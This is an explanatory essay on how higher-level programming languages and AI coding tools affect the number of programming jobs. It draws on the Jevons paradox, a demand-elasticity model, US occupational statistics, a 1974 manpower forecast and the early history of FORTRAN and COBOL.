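# Programming languages, AI coding tools and the number of programmers

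## How cheaper programming can add or remove programming jobs

The earliest programmers wrote a computer's instructions almost one at a time, in the machine's own numeric codes or a thin shorthand for them. From the 1950s on, new languages let one written statement stand for many machine instructions, so a given program took less work to write. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) recall in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each arrived with prominent hopes that people outside the trade would soon write their own programs. Yet by their figures, US programmer employment grew from near zero around 1950 to millions today.

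The growth in programming jobs does not by itself show that easier languages caused it, or that AI tools that write code will repeat it. Cheaper programming adds jobs if buyers respond by wanting much more software, and removes them if buyers want only a little more. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, so the US figures would look much the same if the languages had cut jobs while cheaper computers added even more.

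### What a higher-level language saves

Take a payroll program that has to work out one person's pay: hours times hourly rate, plus a bonus. Assembly language is a notation in which each statement corresponds to roughly one machine instruction. On the type of processor found in most desktop computers, the calculation takes four of them:

```
mov   eax, [hours]    ; fetch the hours
imul  eax, [rate]     ; multiply by the rate
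add   eax, [bonus]    ; add the bonus
mov   [pay], eax      ; store the result
```

The writer has to know that the processor works on numbers in a few small slots, of which `eax` is one, and has to move each number in and out. In a higher-level language, where one statement stands for many machine instructions, the whole job is

```
pay = hours * rate + bonus
```

and a compiler, a program that translates such statements into machine instructions, produces the four lines or something close to them. Most of the saving lies in what the writer no longer needs to know. If people can work fractions of an hour, the assembly programmer needs a different set of instructions, while the formula stays as it is. The formula also serves a different make of processor, for which the assembly programmer would have to start again.

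Neither version supplies the rule for working out pay. Someone still has to find out whether overtime earns a higher rate, and someone has to check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If the share is 30%, a language that halves coding time raises a programmer's total output by about 18%.

### Software, people who program and people paid to program

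Arguments about programmers' jobs often confuse the number of jobs with the amount of software made or the number of people who program. The amount of software made can rise while the number of people paid to make it falls, as happens in a factory when output per worker grows faster than sales. The number of people who program can rise while the number of programming jobs stays the same, because some people write programs, queries or spreadsheet formulas for their own work without holding a programming job. An accountant who builds a budget with spreadsheet formulas is one of these end-user programmers.

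Narayanan and Kapoor write that the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold. That figure measures output, and nothing about jobs follows from it alone. They also consider the possibility that people will make far more software and spend more hours making it, with lawyers and other specialists doing the work instead of software engineers. They bet against this, but it is a coherent possibility. It would mean more software and more people programming, with fewer people paid as programmers.

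The count of paid programmers depends on which job titles are included. US statistics separate "computer programmers", who write and test code, usually to other people's specifications, from "software developers", who also work out what to build. The number of computer programmers has been declining for decades, as Bessen (2026) notes in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, while the number of software developers has grown to about 2.5 million.

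### Jevons on coal and on labour

The best-known argument that needing less labour for a task can lead to more jobs comes from *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book by the English economist William Stanley Jevons on how long Britain's coal would last. Jevons argued that people used so much coal precisely because they had learned to use it more efficiently. Many of his contemporaries expected better engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

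Jevons argued that if blast furnaces needed less coal per ton of iron, profits would rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron would then fall and buyers would take more of it, until the coal burned by extra furnaces more than offset the savings at the existing ones. He reported that in Scotland, the coal burned per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption had then risen tenfold. Scottish iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

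Jevons's extreme case was Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Similarly, nobody is hired to write a program that would cost more than it is worth, but a language that lowers the cost of writing it can create work for a programmer.

Jevons admitted that the result might fail within a single branch of industry, but he expected progress in one branch to increase activity in the others, so that total coal use would still rise. Similarly, a bank might need fewer programmers while car makers and hospitals hire more. A fall or rise in the number of programmers at one kind of employer therefore neither refutes nor confirms the argument.

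Jevons applied this reasoning to labour before he applied it to coal. He presented coal as another instance of a principle already familiar from machinery, which puts labourers out of work for a while but then increases employment, because the product becomes cheaper and demand for it grows. His example was the seamstress, who he thought had perhaps never been harmed by the sewing machine and had often gained in wages, though he gave no figures for this.

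In his 2024 post *Jevons paradox*, the software developer Simon Willison applied the idea to AI-written code, arguing that if the price of writing code falls far enough, demand for custom software could rise so much that employers want more engineers. Two years later Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, proposed a "Jevons employment effect" for law, accounting and consulting. Angelo (2026), who reported Slok's note in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, pointed out that the effect requires demand that high prices had held back, and that in some trades most of the demand may already have been met.

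### When demand is elastic enough

Employment equals output divided by output per programmer. If Q is the quantity of software sold and A is the factor by which output per programmer rises, employment therefore changes in proportion to Q/A. Assume for now that programmers' pay is the only cost of making software, that pay per programmer stays the same, and that competition passes every saving on to buyers. The price of software then falls in proportion to 1/A.

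How much more software buyers take depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, Q grows by the factor A^e. Dividing by A gives the change in employment:

**employment is multiplied by A^(e−1)**

When programming becomes cheaper, the number of jobs grows if the elasticity of demand, e, is above 1 (elastic demand) and shrinks if it is below 1 (inelastic demand). At exactly 1, the extra demand for software offsets the drop in labor needed to produce each unit, so the number of jobs stays the same however much productivity rises.

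Suppose programmers' productivity doubles and the price of software halves. If the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1.5, buyers take 2.83 times as much software, and since each unit takes half the labour, employment rises to 1.41 times its old level. If e is 0.5, buyers take 1.41 times as much software and employment falls to 0.71 of its old level. Software output rises in both cases, so the direction of employment can't be inferred from output growth alone.

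Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes the limiting case with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers want roughly as many calculators as before, nine workers lose their jobs. In the formula, A = 10 and e = 0, which leaves a tenth of the workforce. Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) describes the same forces within a single firm. It separates the scale of software production, which raises the demand for labour, from productivity on existing tasks, which lowers it. It also includes the movement of tasks between roles and levels of seniority, which the formula leaves out because it has only one kind of programmer.

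If programmers are scarce, some of the extra demand raises their pay, and fewer new jobs appear than the formula gives. If sellers keep the savings as profit, the price does not fall and the number of jobs shrinks at any elasticity. The formula also assumes that software still needs a person to make it, which might not be true if AI systems become capable enough.

### When pay is only part of the cost

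Programmers' pay is only part of the cost of software. An application also takes computers, managers and sales staff, and the buyer has to spend money and effort fitting it into the business. Let s be programmers' share of the total cost. If programmers become 1% more productive and the other costs per unit of software stay the same, the total cost per unit falls by s percent. If buyers take e percent more software for each 1% fall in total cost, they take s × e percent more, and employment changes by (s × e − 1) percent. Jobs grow only if s × e exceeds 1, so e must exceed 2 when s is one half and 4 when s is one quarter.

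That condition applies to a small productivity gain. A large gain requires a higher elasticity to keep employment from falling, because programmers' share of the cost shrinks as programming gets cheaper. Suppose an application costs 100, half of it programmers' pay, and productivity doubles. The cost falls to 75. With an elasticity of 1.5, the amount of software rises to 1.54 times its previous level, but the number of programmers falls to 0.77 times its previous level. The same elasticity multiplied employment by 1.41 when pay was the whole cost. To keep employment level, e would have to be about 2.4. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation, in which doubling the efficiency of the technological part of a job raises output from 10 to about 13.3, because the human part has not improved.

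The condition assumes that a unit of software needs fixed amounts of every other input. If a firm can replace things it used to buy with cheap code, the threshold falls back towards 1.

An example in Rutt's *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* suggests that the other costs are large. A hypothetical manufacturer with 50 employees has a business system they dislike and schedules production on a whiteboard. Custom software would help, but nobody at the company can specify it, manage the project or deal with breakdowns. A better language doesn't remove those costs. Rutt, who has spent his career building software companies and expects developer jobs to grow, calls this the weakest link in his argument. He replies that the obstacle also shrinks as code gets cheaper, because a firm that saves enough on code can afford a part-time technical employee.

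### Cheaper computers as a rival explanation

Cheaper machines can also increase the number of programmers. Software buyers pay for both the program and the machine that runs it, so a cheaper machine raises demand for software whatever language people write it in. A rise in the number of programmers after a new language arrives is therefore not enough to show that s × e exceeded 1.

The invented application that costs 100 shows how misleading this can be if computers make up all of the other 50 and e stays at 1.5.

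| What changes | Cost of the application | Software bought | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Programmers become twice as productive | 75 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Computers halve in price | 75 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Both | 50 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

In the last row, productivity doubles and employment rises by 41%, but with cheaper computers and no new language, employment would have risen by 54%. The language therefore reduced employment relative to what it would have been, even though employment grew overall. If e is 3 instead, cheaper computers alone would multiply employment by 2.37, and adding the language would raise that multiple to 4. Because employment rises in both cases, the rise alone doesn't show whether the language added or removed jobs.

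Separating the effect of better programming languages from that of cheaper computers requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without one of these changes. For FORTRAN, that means a 1960s in which computing prices fell just as much but programmers had nothing better than assembly language, and there is no such period to study. The two changes are also hard to separate because each helped the other. A compiler uses machine time, so cheaper machines made it worthwhile to have the computer translate the code. Tam (1996), in *Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing*, studied how US organisations responded to changes in mainframe prices from 1955 to 1984, when most of the early languages spread, but the formula requires the response to the price of programs.

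### How elastic is the demand for software?

No published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly "price elastic" and contrast it with farming, where mechanisation destroyed jobs because people can eat only so much. The contrast is a good reason to suspect that the elasticity is high, but it doesn't provide an estimate.

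Bessen, an economist who studies automation, comes closest to a measurement. He finds that the real output of US software has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, though he considers the later period too short to be more than suggestive. Output grew faster than productivity, so the number of developers rose, and he concludes that demand is elastic. He gives no elasticity, but his figures can be used to estimate one. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.2% a year. If prices fell at that rate and nothing else affected demand, e would be a little over 2. Other things also raised demand, including smartphones, faster networks, cloud computing and richer customers, so this calculation probably overstates e. Even if e were about 2, cheaper programming would add jobs only if programmers'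 pay made up roughly half the cost of software or more.

Better data would be hard to get, because much software has no price. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most software engineers work in-house at firms outside the software industry, and those firms do not sell the programs they write for themselves. The software price index in the US national accounts is based largely on licence prices and on the wages of programmers and systems analysts, with an adjustment for productivity, so an elasticity estimated from it would partly measure wages. Researchers have estimated elasticities for individual packaged titles from online retail data, but when the price of one title falls, some of its new buyers would otherwise have bought a rival title, so they add nothing to total demand.

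One study of the wider market, Lu, Thompson and Tu's *Computers and Packaged Software*, measured how US spending on these goods responded to income between 1992 and 2003. Firms' spending rose more slowly than their income, while households' spending rose faster than theirs. Government agencies bought less as their incomes rose. These figures help to account for the effect of economic growth on demand, but they don't measure the response to price.

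Modellers therefore have to assume a value for the elasticity, and their results depend heavily on it. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market that AI workers enter. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an assumed elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4 and by 0.3 points at 8. Although 1.5 is above the threshold in the simple formula, human jobs still disappear because firms in the simulation can hire AI workers instead.

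*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether cheaper production will increase demand for software more than proportionally. So does *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the US Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto. They think a more than proportional increase is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. If they are right, e is lower in the first year or two after a new tool arrives than a decade later, and programmers' employment could still grow after an early fall.

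## The number of programmers in the United States since 1960

No single count of American programmers runs from 1960 to the present. The longest official record begins in 1970 and covers all computer occupations, from programmers to help-desk staff. In *Occupations in Information Technology*, Beckhusen (2016) made the Census Bureau's figures for 1970 to 2014 comparable by converting them to one list of occupations.

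| Year | People in computer occupations | Share of the labour force | Computer occupations on the Census list that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% | 2 |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% | 8 |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% | 12 |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% | 12 |
| 2025 | 5.5 million | 3.5% of employees | different survey |

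The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which is based on a survey of employers, whereas the Census Bureau surveys households. Employers reported 4,827,720 computer jobs in May 2025. The table adds 670,570 computer and information systems managers because the Census Bureau includes them in its total. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed and the unemployed, so the 2025 figure is probably a little low compared with the earlier ones.

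Between 1970 and 2014 the number of computer workers grew tenfold, and their share of the labour force rose about fivefold. Growth was fastest in the 1990s, when the number more than doubled, and then slowed so sharply that the share was the same in 2010 as in 2000. Beckhusen connects the long rise with the spread of the personal computer, the rapid growth of the 1990s with the technology boom, and the slowdown with the crash that followed. The arrival of a new programming language explains none of these changes. The table starts in 1970, when FORTRAN and COBOL were already about a decade old, so it doesn't cover the years in which they took over from assembly language.

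Most of the people in these totals do not write software for a living. In 2014 software developers made up 25% of them, computer programmers 9.9% and web developers 4.3%, together about 1.7 million people. The rest supported users, ran networks and databases, analysed systems or managed departments. In the 2025 employer survey the same three titles accounted for 1.85 million jobs.

### Before 1970

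The Bureau of Labor Statistics included a special report on programmers in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (1958). But the census had no computer occupations before 1970, so it counted people who wrote programs in 1960 under other occupations.

Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) reaches back further, with estimates for "mathematicians/information technologists": 4,000 people in 1950, 18,000 in 1960, 157,000 in 1970 and 1,881,000 in 2000. The group grew about a hundredfold between 1960 and 2000, but it includes mathematicians who never used a computer and leaves out programmers. The table counts programmers together with technicians, at 181,000 in 1960 and 397,000 in 1970, and gives no separate figures for either.

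*Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the number of people in computer jobs at 765,200 in 1970 and noted that it had more than quadrupled during the 1960s. There were therefore fewer than about 190,000 such people in 1960. In 1970, 176,500 of them were programmers, a little under a quarter. If the share was the same in 1960, when COBOL came out, the country had fewer than roughly 45,000 programmers that year.

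### Three occupations become twelve

In 1970 the Census Bureau divided computer workers into programmers, systems analysts and a remainder it called "computer specialists". Systems analysts worked out what a computer system should do for a business or laboratory, and programmers wrote the code for it. In 1980 the Bureau merged the analysts with the remainder, leaving two occupations. In 2000 it divided the field into eight, including computer software engineers and support specialists, and by 2010 into twelve, including web developers and information security analysts for the first time.

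Every revision of the occupational codes breaks the comparison with earlier years, and statisticians use estimates to restore it. For the change between 1970 and 1980, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Occupation of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force by Sex* (1984), staff reread the job descriptions of about 120,000 workers on microfilmed 1970 forms and coded them again under the 1980 rules. They used the two sets of codes to calculate adjustment factors for the whole country. The sample covered roughly one worker in 665. If it mirrored the labour force, it included about 265 programmers, enough for a tolerable adjustment. Some smaller occupations were estimated at zero for 1970 only because nobody in the sample had held them.

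Later conversions are more complicated. To estimate the number of network architects in 2000, when the title did not exist, Beckhusen's method adds 26% of network systems and data communications analysts to 2% of computer scientists and systems analysts. The totals in the first table also include people whose jobs in 1970 or 1980 were outside the computer occupations but would have been included under the 2010 rules.

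The historian Nathan Ensmenger charts the government's programmer figures in *How many programmers are there?*, a post on his website, The Computer Boys, but he is not convinced that they are at all accurate. He argues that "programmer" was always a vague word and that many people who worked on programs did not think of themselves mainly as programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also began tracking programmers only in 1972, and it changed its categories and methods in 1983 and 2000. A reader of the post pointed out that more than 1.1 million people had used the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in 2012, about twice the official number of US programmers, and Ensmenger agreed that the official figures were probably too low. The comparison is weak evidence because the forum's users live all over the world, but his point about categories is sound.

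His doubts apply much more to individual job titles than to the total number of computer workers. When the Census Bureau reclassifies a person from "programmer" to "software engineer", the number of programmers falls but the number of computer workers stays the same. The tenfold rise in computer workers since 1970 is therefore much more reliable than any count of programmers in a given year.

### The forecast of 1974

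Critchlow and colleagues tried to predict how many computer workers the United States would need in 1980. They expected easier programming languages to hold down the demand for programmers, so their study is an early test of the reasoning that people now apply to AI coding tools.

The National Science Foundation paid for the work. The researchers interviewed officials at seven leading computer manufacturers. They then visited 136 organisations that used computers, chosen by industry and size from a commercial list of about 20,000 computer sites, and obtained usable answers on technology from 132. They also used the Bureau's standard forecasting table, which gives each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry. To forecast an occupation's employment, the Bureau projected the number of jobs in each industry and the occupation's share of them, multiplied the two, and added up the results.

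| Occupation | 1970 | Forecast for 1980 | 1980 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 176,500 | 250,000 | about 334,000 |
| Systems analysts | 102,700 | 165,000 | see text |
| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | 150,000 | 275,000 | about 408,000 |
| Keypunch operators | 300,000 | 235,000 | title replaced |
| Data processing machine repairers | 36,000 | 72,600 | |
| Total | 765,200 | 997,600 | |

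The 1974 study's total for 1970, 765,200, is far above the 450,000 in the Census series because the two cover different occupations. The study included 300,000 keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, and 186,000 machine operators and repairers. Beckhusen's list of computer occupations has none of these jobs, but it includes managers, support staff and others whom the study left out. Only the 279,200 programmers and analysts appear in both.

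Critchlow and colleagues expected better machines and software to attract new users and new applications, which would need programs. They also expected easier languages by the end of the decade, more ready-made packages, and programming functions built into the hardware, which would slow the growth in demand for programmers by requiring "fewer programmer man-hours per computer application". Overall, they projected that programmer employment would grow 42% over ten years, faster than employment as a whole but much more slowly than in the 1960s.

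The manufacturers disagreed. One official thought that programs able to write simpler programs would stabilise the number of programmers and lower the skill they needed. Another expected that moving common functions into hardware would have no major effect for five years, but possibly a dramatic one by 1985. A third said that languages for ordinary users would not displace programmers, because somebody would still have to design the overall system. All three opinions closely resemble ones in the current debate about AI.

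### How many programmers there were in 1980

The closest check on the forecast is the 1980 census. IPUMS USA's *Codes and Frequencies*, part of a research archive of census records, lists 3,336 computer programmers in a 1% sample of the population, which implies roughly 334,000 nationwide. Chance error in this estimate is about 3% either way. By this count, the number of programmers grew by 89% in the decade, more than twice the forecast rate.

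The forecast covered only people in work, while the census also recorded the last occupation of people who had no job but had worked since 1975. Employment was therefore somewhat below 334,000. But for the forecast to have been right, a quarter of the 334,000 would have had to be out of work, which is hard to believe of an occupation growing so quickly. The 1980 change of classification matters little here, because it merged analysts with other specialists but kept programmers as a separate occupation.

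The outcome for systems analysts is less certain, because the nearest figure also includes mathematicians and statisticians. That group, the mathematicians and information technologists mentioned earlier, grew by 160,000 during the 1970s, while Critchlow and colleagues had expected only 62,300 more analysts. Analysts probably exceeded their forecast too, since otherwise the mathematicians and statisticians would have had to increase by close to 100,000, and the whole group numbered only 157,000 at the start of the decade. Computer operators exceeded their forecast by the widest margin of the three. The census found about 408,000 of them in 1980, against a forecast of 275,000, even though their supervisors were now classified separately.

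### Why the forecast was too low

Critchlow and colleagues were probably right about the direction of change in "man-hours per application", but they were wrong about demand. The recession of 1970 had hurt computer employment, and they believed that so many organisations already had computers that few new customers remained. In terms of the employment formula, they foresaw the rise in A but underestimated the rise in Q.

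The survey's design made this mistake easier to make. The researchers chose every site from a list of places that already had a computer, so they heard nothing from the firms that would buy their first one later in the decade. Existing users were also a poor guide to new uses. When asked which applications they expected to add or expand, sites most often named business forecasting, but only 12 of the 132 did so, and eight of those 12 expected no effect on their staff.

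A misjudgement about programming languages does not explain the whole error, however, because the Bureau also underestimated employment in occupations unrelated to programming. *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (Carey and Kasunic, 1982) compared a separate set of the Bureau's projections, covering 160 occupations, with actual employment in 1980. Changes of classification left only 64 comparable occupations, none of which was a computer job. The projections missed by 22.4% on average. Employment in each of the 15 fastest-growing occupations was higher than projected. The Bureau had underestimated the number of lawyers and judges by 37% and the number of psychologists by 47%.

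The forecast for programmers fell short of the census figure by about 25%, or by less allowing for people out of work. That is an ordinary error for a fast-growing occupation. Carey and Kasunic found that the projections for occupations that grew by more than half were off by 30% on average. A straight-line extrapolation of past employment would have been closer than the Bureau's projection in 46 of the 64 cases. The Bureau's forecasters tended to expect rapid growth to slow sooner than it did, including among programmers.

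The 1974 study predicted slower growth in the number of programmers, not a decline, and growth did slow after the 1960s. The study did not claim to measure the effect of easier languages alone. That effect cannot be determined from the later number of programmers either, because computers also became cheaper throughout the 1970s.

### Keypunch operators

Critchlow and colleagues expected the number of keypunch operators to fall by 22%, even though they expected the quantity of data going into computers to rise greatly. This was the only occupation for which they forecast a decline, and it was also the largest, with two out of five people in the computer occupations they covered in 1970.

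They had seen the number of keypunch operators falling at some of the sites they visited. Five sites had machines that read printed text directly, and three of the five had cut their keypunch staff. One had moved 90% of its data entry to new equipment, including the text readers, and reduced the staff by 20%. Of 21 sites with computer terminals, seven reported fewer keypunch operators, five reported no change and one had added staff because its terminal was slower than the machine it replaced. The sites reported only a few changes of any kind in software, so the forecast for programmers was based mainly on what manufacturers and users expected.

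Terminals sped up typing and also moved it to people outside the occupation. When an airline put terminals in its ticket offices, ticket agents entered the data themselves, so keypunch operators at the computer centre didn't have to type it again. One manufacturer expected people outside computer jobs to perform 90% of all terminal operations. The total time spent typing data could therefore rise while the specialist occupation shrank. The same could happen to programming if users wrote their own programs.

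The actual change in the number of keypunch operators is hard to measure, because the 1980 census replaced that title with "data-entry keyers", which also covers people typing at terminals. The forecast decline would not have required mass dismissals. Critchlow and colleagues estimated that about 175,000 keypunch operators would leave the labour force during the decade, many of them women with family responsibilities, so employers could cut 65,000 positions and still have about 110,000 vacancies to fill.

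### The disappearing "computer programmer"

Since 2000 the number of people employed as "computer programmers" has fallen, while the number of people who make software has risen. In 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey showed about 530,000 computer programmers and about 640,000 software engineers, the title that later became "software developer". By May 2025 there were 92,230 programmers, a fall of more than four fifths, and 1,687,890 developers. Employers now report fewer computer programmers than the Bureau estimated for 1970.

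Household surveys give the same direction and very different numbers.

| Year | Who was asked | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Bureau estimate | 176,500 | no such title |
| 1980 | households | about 334,000 | no such title |
| 2000 | employers | about 530,000 | about 640,000 |
| 2014 | households | about 440,000 | 1.1 million |
| about 2024 | households | over 250,000 | 2.0 million |
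| 2025 | employers | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |

The figure of 2.0 million, up from 1.15 million in 2018, comes from *Software developers*, a page on Data USA, a website that compiles federal statistics. Data USA's *Computer programmers* shows more than 250,000 people in the three most common education groups alone, nearly three times the number employers report. Bessen's figure of about 2.5 million developers is higher than any in the table, which suggests how much the count depends on the survey and the job titles included.

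The gap probably arises because workers describe their own jobs in the household survey, while companies describe them in the employer survey. Household survey staff match each person's description to an occupation, so someone who writes "computer programmer" will usually be counted as one. In the employer survey, a company that calls its staff "developers" will report them as developers, even if some of them call themselves programmers.

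#### Reclassification

Ensmenger attributes the decline in programmer jobs after 2000 partly to the reclassification of some programmers under the new categories. Moving people from the programmer title to the developer title would leave the combined total unchanged, but that total rose. In the employer survey, it grew roughly 50%, from about 1.17 million jobs in 2000 to 1.78 million in 2025. In the household figures, it rose from about 1.5 million in 2014 to almost 2.3 million in 2024. Even if every lost programmer job had become a developer job, relabelling would account for only about 40% of the new developer jobs in the employer survey.

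So reclassification could explain the whole fall in the number of programmers, but not the growth of the two groups together. It is probably not the only reason for the fall, because the official list of occupations changes only every decade or so, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the decline to continue under the present list. The Bureau's *Computer Programmers* gives 121,200 jobs for 2024 and projects a 6% fall by 2034, which must have some cause other than reclassification.

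#### Offshoring

Vault, a publisher of careers guides, attributes the decline to technologies that remove routine programming work, employers who send programming jobs overseas, and computer users who can now write their own programs. Programmers, as official statistics define them, mostly write code to specifications. That work is easier to send overseas than the work of developers, who need to talk with the people who will use the program.

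Vault gives no numbers for offshoring, and US employment surveys can't provide them because they don't count jobs that American companies fill in India. This limits what the decline can prove about the effects of cheaper programming. If a programmer in Bangalore now writes the code that one in Ohio used to write, the US count falls even though demand for programmers' labour hasn't. The decline would then overstate how many programming jobs better tools had removed.

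#### A change in the work

The statistical rules tend to classify someone who both designs and writes a program as a developer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as drawing up diagrams and models for programmers to code, but also notes that some developers write the code themselves. The more common this becomes, the fewer people are counted as programmers.

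The merger of programming and analysis was visible half a century ago. In the 1974 study, Critchlow and colleagues found people with the title "programmer-analyst" at 14 sites. They made up about a tenth of everyone doing programming or analysis, and the researchers suggested that the two occupations might be growing together. At small sites the manager often did both kinds of work, so the payroll listed neither a programmer nor an analyst. A respondent at one site said that new software let staff spend less time on routine coding and more on analysis. The researchers thought that people in other computer jobs might eventually take over coding altogether.

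Easier languages and tools make such a merger more practical. If writing a program from a finished design takes weeks, an employer may save money by giving the coding to a lower-paid specialist. But if it takes only an afternoon, explaining the design to someone else can take longer than writing the code. The designer then does the remaining coding, and the separate coder's job disappears.

Judging by pay, employers do not seem to use "programmer" and "developer" interchangeably. In May 2025 programmers earned an average of $105,170 a year and developers $148,100, about 41% more. A programmer whose job disappeared therefore could not count on moving into one of the new developer jobs. The counts show how many people held each title in a given year but do not track individuals, so many former programmers may have left the trade even as the number of developers grew.

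The evidence favours a mixture of explanations. Relabelling must have been substantial around 2000, when the census list went from two computer occupations to eight, and the label is still unsettled, since employer and household counts differ. Offshoring probably removed some of the work that came with ready-made specifications, but how much is unknown. The decline in pure coding jobs also looks real, and it is the part most relevant to AI tools, because turning a specification into code is what they do most directly. The 1974 study was too pessimistic about programmers for its own decade, but its suggestion that coding would pass to people with other duties fits the period after 2000 fairly well.

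## FORTRAN and COBOL

The hope that people with other duties would take over coding predates the 1974 study. The IBM team behind FORTRAN, released in 1957, wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs. The committee behind COBOL, whose first specifications date from 1959, wanted managers to be able to read programs. Computer jobs more than quadrupled during the 1960s, the first decade in which employers could use both languages. The claim that easier languages increase the number of programmers rests largely on this overlap in timing.

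### What programming cost in 1954

FORTRAN began with a letter that John Backus, an IBM programmer, wrote to his boss, Cuthbert Hurd, in late 1953. Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that his argument was economic. The programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging, the search for errors in programs, took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If the programmers and the computer each cost 50 and debugging took half the computer's time, writing and debugging programs would use up 75 of every 100 spent, leaving 25 for running finished programs. Backus expected the share spent on programming and debugging to grow as computers became cheaper.

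IBM presumably saw that a customer in this position had little reason to rent a bigger machine. Backus believes the economic need was one reason his superiors paid for a growing team for five years without asking for a formal budget. The team expected to finish in six months and took more than two years.

Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, set out to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. In one job they describe, a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The computer translated them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but he found the faulty statement, rewrote it and got the right answer. He thought coding the job by hand might have taken three days. The number of lines therefore fell about twentyfold but the time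 only about sixfold, since a programmer has to think about a problem in any language. The team chose this example itself and warned that a single case seldom gives a good measure.

Figures from a customer, General Motors Research Laboratories, are better evidence. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations there, reported in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that programming and coding in FORTRAN took between a fifth and a tenth of the effort that assembly language had required, excluding time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of preparing a typical program, counting people and machine time, fell by a factor of 2.5.

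### Why the code had to be fast

Programmers in 1954 had good reason to doubt that a machine could do this work well. The systems of the time that made programming easier slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. The systems spent most of their time on floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers. Early computers had no circuits for it, so they ran a subroutine, a ready-made piece of program, for every operation.

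While those floating-point subroutines took most of a program's running time, inefficient code around them hardly mattered. It mattered more on the IBM 704, the computer for which Backus's team designed FORTRAN, because its floating-point circuits were about ten times faster than the subroutines. If a program spends 100 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on everything else, a compiler that doubles the time for everything else lengthens the run by 9%. If the arithmetic takes only 10 seconds, the same compiler lengthens the run by 50%.

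Slow code could easily cancel the saving in programmers' time, because a customer pays to write a program once but pays to run it every time. If a program costs 50 to write by hand and 1 per run, a compiler that cuts the writing cost to 10 but doubles the running cost saves money only if the program runs fewer than 40 times. The 704's main customers were aerospace firms with large calculations. Backus thought that if FORTRAN programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, acceptance would be "in serious danger".

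His team therefore thought that designing the language was easy and that writing the compiler was the real problem. For example, a program can find an entry in a table stored column by column by multiplying the column number by the length of a column and adding the row number. A good programmer working through the table in order would instead add a constant to the previous address. The compiler had to analyse the whole program to find where it could do the same. It also simulated the program's run to estimate which parts would run most often, and used the results to share out the 704's three index registers, which held such addresses. Backus recalled in *Transcript of Presentation* that the team sometimes took the compiled code for a mistake, studied it and found that it was correct.

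Customers switched quickly after IBM distributed the compiler in April 1957. A survey of 26 sites a year later found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use.

### "Automatic programming" and its doubters

In the early 1950s people applied the phrase "automatic programming" to almost anything that spared a programmer clerical work. Backus writes that for some it meant only writing short letter codes instead of numeric ones, and for others it meant fetching subroutines from a library. Promoters credited their systems with an almost human understanding of the user's needs, but the systems turned out to be slow and full of exceptions.

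In its 1954 report on the planned language, Backus's team also predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called the team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The first compiler explained errors poorly. It reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction", a message that Ryckman said beginners could never understand.

In 1952 Grace Hopper, a mathematician who directed programming research at the computer maker Remington Rand, finished A-0, a program that copied subroutines from a library and joined them into a new program. It was the first program to be called a "compiler". Hopper met resistance from colleagues, who told her that computers could only do arithmetic and so could not write programs. In her *Keynote Address* (1978), she recalled taking 200 copies of a paper about A-0 to a 1952 conference in Pittsburgh and carrying about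 100 of them home.

Managers were about as hard to persuade as users. When Hopper proposed that business programs use English words, she was told that computers could not understand English. Her team built a small working model and replaced its English words with French and then German ones to show that the words were only codes. The managers concluded that she wanted to program in foreign languages, and it took her four months to reassure them.

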